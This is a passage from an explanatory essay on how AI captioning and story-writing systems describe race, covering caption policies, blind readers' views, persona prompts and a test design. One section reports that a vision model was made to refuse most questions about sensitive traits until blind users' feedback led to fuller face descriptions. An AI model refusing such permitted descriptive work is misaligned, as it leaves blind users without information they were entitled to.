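These cases show that developers sometimes add such words to a system deliberately, but these additions can't explain the parallel-image results. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the same prompts for every picture, so an added "diverse" would have affected both groups. The added words could affect later models indirectly, if developers train them on generated pictures together with the altered prompts. A model might then learn to associate "diverse" with faces that are not white.

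## What should a system write instead?

A system that captions a photograph of a Black woman at a bus stop has at least four alternatives to "an urban woman".

| Policy | The Black woman | The white woman |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention race | "A woman in a grey coat reads at a bus stop." | the same |
| Name everyone's race | "A Black woman in a grey coat reads at a bus stop." | "A white woman in a grey coat reads at a bus stop." |
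| Name race only when relevant | names it if the picture illustrates, say, an article on who appears in advertisements | the same rule |
| Describe visible features | "A woman with dark brown skin, in a grey coat, reads at a bus stop." | "A woman with light skin, in a grey coat, reads at a bus stop." |

The choice matters most to people who can't see the picture. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud, including any written descriptions of its images. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users about these descriptions. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of color, and 11 were transgender or non-binary (three belonged to both groups), so they knew the problem both as readers and as people whom others describe. The researchers recruited some of them through activist groups, so the participants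 probably had stronger views on the subject than most blind people do.

### Leaving race out

A system that never mentions race can't get it wrong. Four of the 17 participants of color could pass for white, so a system that judged race by appearance would probably mislabel them. Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that other people had misdescribed their race or gender, and 13 said it had affected them badly. Those 13 included nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants but only four of the 17 participants of color, so mistakes about gender seem to have hurt more.

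Blind readers also have trouble catching mistakes. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* summarises an article by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used an AI app to check her appearance. She wrote that blind people have little choice but to trust what the system tells them.

The objection to leaving race out is that it withholds something sighted people see at once. One of Bennett's participants said that blind people should get comparable clues, and that omitting these implies blind people don't need them. Some participants also thought that people assume everyone is white unless told otherwise. If so, readers will assume that a person is white when a caption doesn't mention race.

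The way people describe themselves is weak support for leaving race out of descriptions of strangers. Of the 22 participants who posted photos at least monthly, only three regularly included their race, gender and disabilities. But most of the others left these out because their friends already knew, and 11 said they would consider including them in a public post.

### Naming everyone's race

If a system writes "white" as readily as "Black", white is no longer the default that goes unmentioned. Blind readers also learn what a sighted person would probably have assumed. Two of Bennett's participants wanted sighted describers to share such assumptions instead of hiding them behind careful wording.

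Others worried that captions would overemphasize race. A sighted person may notice a woman's book or coat before her race, but a caption that begins "A Black woman" always puts race first. Naming race in every caption also requires the most guesses about people's race.

A system could name race only when it is nearly certain. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach in the automatic image descriptions Facebook introduced in 2016. The software needed to be about 80 percent confident to mention most things and as much as 98 percent confident for a few sensitive ones. A company representative said that race would require much more than 80 percent.

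Hanley and colleagues argue that confidence is only one of three considerations. The others are whether the category has a stable meaning that anyone can see in a picture, and whether it is worth mentioning. A wheelchair, for example, is easy to define and recognise but may still be irrelevant. Race is difficult on all three counts. A model's confidence reflects the labels it learned from, so if the labellers would have taken a light-skinned Latina for white, the model can be confident and wrong. A confidence threshold could also make the captions uneven again, because a system that recognised some groups more confidently would name them more often.

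### Naming race when it is relevant

Journalists generally prefer this policy. RTDNA's *Guidelines for Racial Identification*, which the American broadcast journalists' association updated on February 1, 2026, say that whether to identify someone's race depends on context. They treat the person as the most reliable source, followed by the family, and advise reporters to consider leaving race out if neither these sources nor other reporting can confirm it. They warn against assuming race from appearance, community, name or hearsay. They make an exception for emergency alerts, because finding a missing child quickly matters more. The Associated Press also accepts "Black" and "white" as adjectives when relevant, but rejects "person of color" for an individual, so that phrase can't replace "a diverse woman" under its rules.

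What blind readers want to know also depends on context. Nineteen of Bennett's 25 participants wanted to know what people looked like when the conversation was about identity. About half wanted this information to judge who was represented in the media, and about half wanted it to find people like themselves.

It is hard to settle who should decide what is relevant. Tolu, a product designer and accessibility advocate, observes that white people may not think or talk about race often. A white person writing descriptions might therefore see race as relevant only when the subject isn't white, which would recreate the old asymmetry. An automatic system may also lack the context needed to decide. Facebook's tool produced "Ten people, car" when an artist ran it on a photograph of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination.

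If one person's race is relevant in a picture, the system can state everyone's race, provided it has a reliable source. It can also give a short description and let the reader ask for more, which works better in a chatbot than in a fixed caption.

### Describing what is visible

Twenty-four of Bennett's 25 participants preferred concrete details such as skin tone and hairstyle to racial labels when the describer couldn't confirm someone's identity. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York similarly recommends the skin-tone terms used for emoji, from light to dark. It allows "black" and "white" where skin tone is obvious, and ethnic terms only where someone has verified them. Sina Bahram, who advised the museum, explains that a describer can see skin colour but has to infer ethnicity.

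Bennett and colleagues use a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane to show how the wording can change with what the describer knows. The caption can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person" because that is how the person identifies. A stranger could write "a person with darker skin", and a caption for friends could just say "Leila".

Describing visible features isn't neutral, however. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" would mean to someone who has never perceived colour. Others feared that sorting people into "light" and "dark" encourages colourism, the preference for lighter skin. Hanley and colleagues add that societies notice certain features because they use them to sort people. Readers also give more weight to each detail in a short caption. If a caption mentions only a person and red nail polish, they may treat the polish as evidence of gender.

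"Dark-skinned" would be a euphemism for "Black" if the system used it only for Black people and never described a white person's skin. When the system describes everyone's skin, the phrase gives the same kind of information about each person, and it is accurate even if the reader draws no conclusion about race. "Urban", used as a stand-in for race, is applied only to some people and is accurate only if the reader infers race from it.

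This policy seems the best default for captions of strangers, as long as the system applies it to everyone. The system should use a racial term when the person has supplied one. But Bennett's participants disagreed about whether AI should describe appearance at all. Six favoured releasing such features, nine wanted to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that AI was suited to the task. Those interviews predate today's much more capable models, so opinions may have changed.

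### What developers' rules cover

Much of what AI developers publish about people in pictures is about identifying them. Anthropic's documentation says its model, Claude, will refuse to name people in images. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the help page for an app that describes pictures to blind people, says its AI can describe pictures containing faces but can't identify the people or give detailed information about them. The AI doesn't describe faces for users in Illinois.

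A rule against naming someone doesn't settle whether a caption should say "Black", "dark-skinned" or neither. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids using its products to promote racial discrimination, but supporters of each of the four policies could say that theirs complies.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a 2023 safety document for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, reports that OpenAI had made the model refuse most requests about sensitive traits, which presumably included race. According to Be My Eyes, feedback from blind users persuaded OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of faces. Even a strict refusal wouldn't prevent euphemisms, because a model can decline to answer "What race is she?" and still call her "urban" in a story.

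### Should a story ignore race?

Writing a story, unlike captioning a picture, requires a model to invent details. Fraser and Kiritchenko expected a fair model to ignore race in their forced-choice questions, but they were less sure about stories. A model would be colour-blind if nobody could tell which of the four parallel images its story was about. Critics of colour-blindness argue that people who ignore race also ignore discrimination, and so help to preserve it. On that view, a model might reasonably give a Black character obstacles that a white character doesn't face.

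Fraser and Kiritchenko also give the opposing argument. A real person's account of surviving hardship can inspire readers, but the benefit of a story about an invented person is less clear. If only Black characters get such stories, the model may spread the stereotype that Black people grow up poor. The researchers conclude that the right answer depends on how people use the system.

The dilemma is easier to handle if we judge many stories together. There is nothing wrong with one story in which Zavier, the Black runner, grew up in a low-income neighbourhood. But suppose a model wrote 100 stories about each runner, and 60 of the stories about Zavier began in poverty, compared with only 5 of those about the white runner. The model would be repeating a stereotype, even though each user saw only one plausible story. When the user hasn't asked for hardship, a sensible default is to make hardship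 about equally common for both men. Users can still request a story about poverty or racism.

Equal rates need not hide real inequality, because race can matter in a story without determining a character's childhood. Fraser and Kiritchenko mention Black runners who take precautions so that nobody mistakes them for criminals fleeing the police. A story could include that experience whether the runner's parents were poor or rich.

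### Prompts that reduce marked vocabulary

The way a user asks for a persona also affects how stereotyped it is. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tests nine types of prompt, which combine three ways of assigning a role with three ways of indicating race and gender:

- **Role:** the prompt tells the model "You are" the person, asks it to "think of" the person, or presents an interview in which the person has already answered a few questions.
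- **Race and gender:** the prompt uses an ordinary phrase ("a Black woman"), a form-like description (a person of race "Black" and gender "female"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Diallo").

The researchers tried every combination on five open models, with 15 groups, one for each pairing of five races and three genders. Each model wrote 27,000 self-descriptions and as many social media bios. The researchers removed any names and racial labels that the model had repeated from the prompt. They then counted the marked words for each group with the method from the first persona study, using white people and men as the defaults.

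Names and interviews both produced fewer marked words in all five models. The table uses the study's regression results to estimate how many marked words appear in Black women's self-descriptions. The baseline prompt is "You are a Black woman", and each other column changes one feature of it.

| Model | "You are a Black woman" | With a name instead | With an interview instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
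| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 8.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 32.5 | 13.6 | 17.2 |

By these estimates, a name removes 52 to 71 percent of the marked words, and an interview removes 44 to 52 percent. The two effects must partly overlap, because adding them would give four of the models fewer than zero marked words. The form-like description helped less, and asking the model to "think of" the person made little consistent difference.

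The researchers also measured the share of self-descriptions that contained stereotyped words such as "resilience" or "heritage". Names and interviews significantly lowered these shares in every model and nearly eliminated non-English self-descriptions for Hispanic personas. When asked in English to "think of" a Hispanic person, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions in another language. When the prompt gave a surname such as Garcia instead, it wrote them all in English.

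Part of the improvement may not be real, because a model can't stereotype a group it fails to recognise. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as French. One produced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris", which avoids stereotypes about Black Americans without portraying a Black American. RTDNA's warning against inferring race from a name applies here too.

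Interviews made some models more likely to drop the role and answer as an AI assistant. Gemma did so in every response for some combinations of prompt and group. The researchers discarded those responses, which left less text to analyse. Fewer words can reach statistical significance in a smaller sample, and this may explain part of Gemma's improvement.

A separate test suggests that the models' output still reflected the group. The models answered 100 survey questions in character, and the researchers compared the answers with those of real Americans. Interviews brought the answers closer to the real group's in four of the five models, and names made the match significantly worse in only one. The test is weak evidence for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma, however, because their answers were generally no closer to people's than random answers would have been.

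Users could easily adopt either technique, but of 47 earlier papers sampled, only four used names and only four used interviews. Neither technique has a direct equivalent for describing a photograph of a stranger. "Urban", "diverse" and "ethnic" are also not among the ten most common marked words for any group, so the study doesn't show how to prevent phrases like "an urban woman". But most of the interview prompts stated the person's race outright and still produced fewer marked words, so a model can evidently name someone's race without filling the description with references to resilience and heritage.

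*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models speculated more about people in images when the context mentioned a disability, and that the effect was stronger when race and gender were involved as well. Targeted instructions and further training on preferred answers each substantially reduced the speculation. Instructing models to describe the same kinds of visible detail for everyone, and to invent nothing about income or origins, might similarly reduce racial stereotypes in captions.

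### Why a banned-word list fails

If a developer banned a model from writing "urban", "ethnic" or "diverse", the model would lose the ordinary uses of those words too. In the earlier invented example, a ban would remove the eight uses of "urban" that stood in for race, along with 34 that described places, clothes or style. The model would also be much less useful to a student of urban planning.

The eight racial uses might not disappear either, because the model could write "inner-city" or "street" instead, or set the story in Atlanta. A word comes to convey race because people keep using it for one group, so a replacement used the same way will eventually convey race too.

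Image descriptions can convey gender even when a system has no words for it. For its early image descriptions, Facebook started with 200 common concepts and removed 103 that were disputed, vague or hard to recognise, including every word for gender. It kept "beard" and "jewelry", which it may have wanted for their own sake, but many readers would infer gender from them.

A narrower rule would exclude the three adjectives only when they describe a single person. It would still allow "an urban street" and "a diverse class", much as the Associated Press accepts "people of color" for groups but not "person of color" for an individual. The rule would not cover other stand-ins for race.

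### A before-and-after test

Researchers can test a remedy by giving the old and new versions of a system the same parallel images and prompts and comparing the outputs. They need to count both explicit racial terms and euphemisms, because a remedy that reduces one may increase the other, as the suppression hypothesis predicts. Annotators should judge what each word means in its sentence without knowing which version wrote it.

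Here are invented results for 100 captions of a Black woman and 100 of a white woman. Each cell gives the number of captions for the Black woman, then for the white woman.

| Version | Explicit racial term | "Urban", "ethnic" or "diverse" meaning race | Another word meaning race | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 30 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 |
| Three words banned | 31 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 4 / 1 |
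| Told not to mention race | 2 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 12 / 1 |
| Told to describe everyone's skin tone | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 94 |

Researchers who counted only the three adjectives would approve the ban, although the model had switched to other words. If they counted only explicit racial terms, they would approve the instruction not to mention race, although euphemisms had doubled. Only the last version treats the two women alike in every column.

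The developer has to choose a policy before running the test, because each policy implies a different target. If the policy is to name everyone's race, for example, the explicit terms should rise to 100 for both women. Researchers should also use many scenes and compare the gap between the women in each scene before and after the change. Adding pictures of empty city streets would show whether the system can still use "urban" literally.

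Counting racial terms and euphemisms isn't enough to evaluate captions, since "Ten people, car" contains neither and would still pass. Researchers should also ask blind readers, including Black readers, whether each caption tells them what they want to know.
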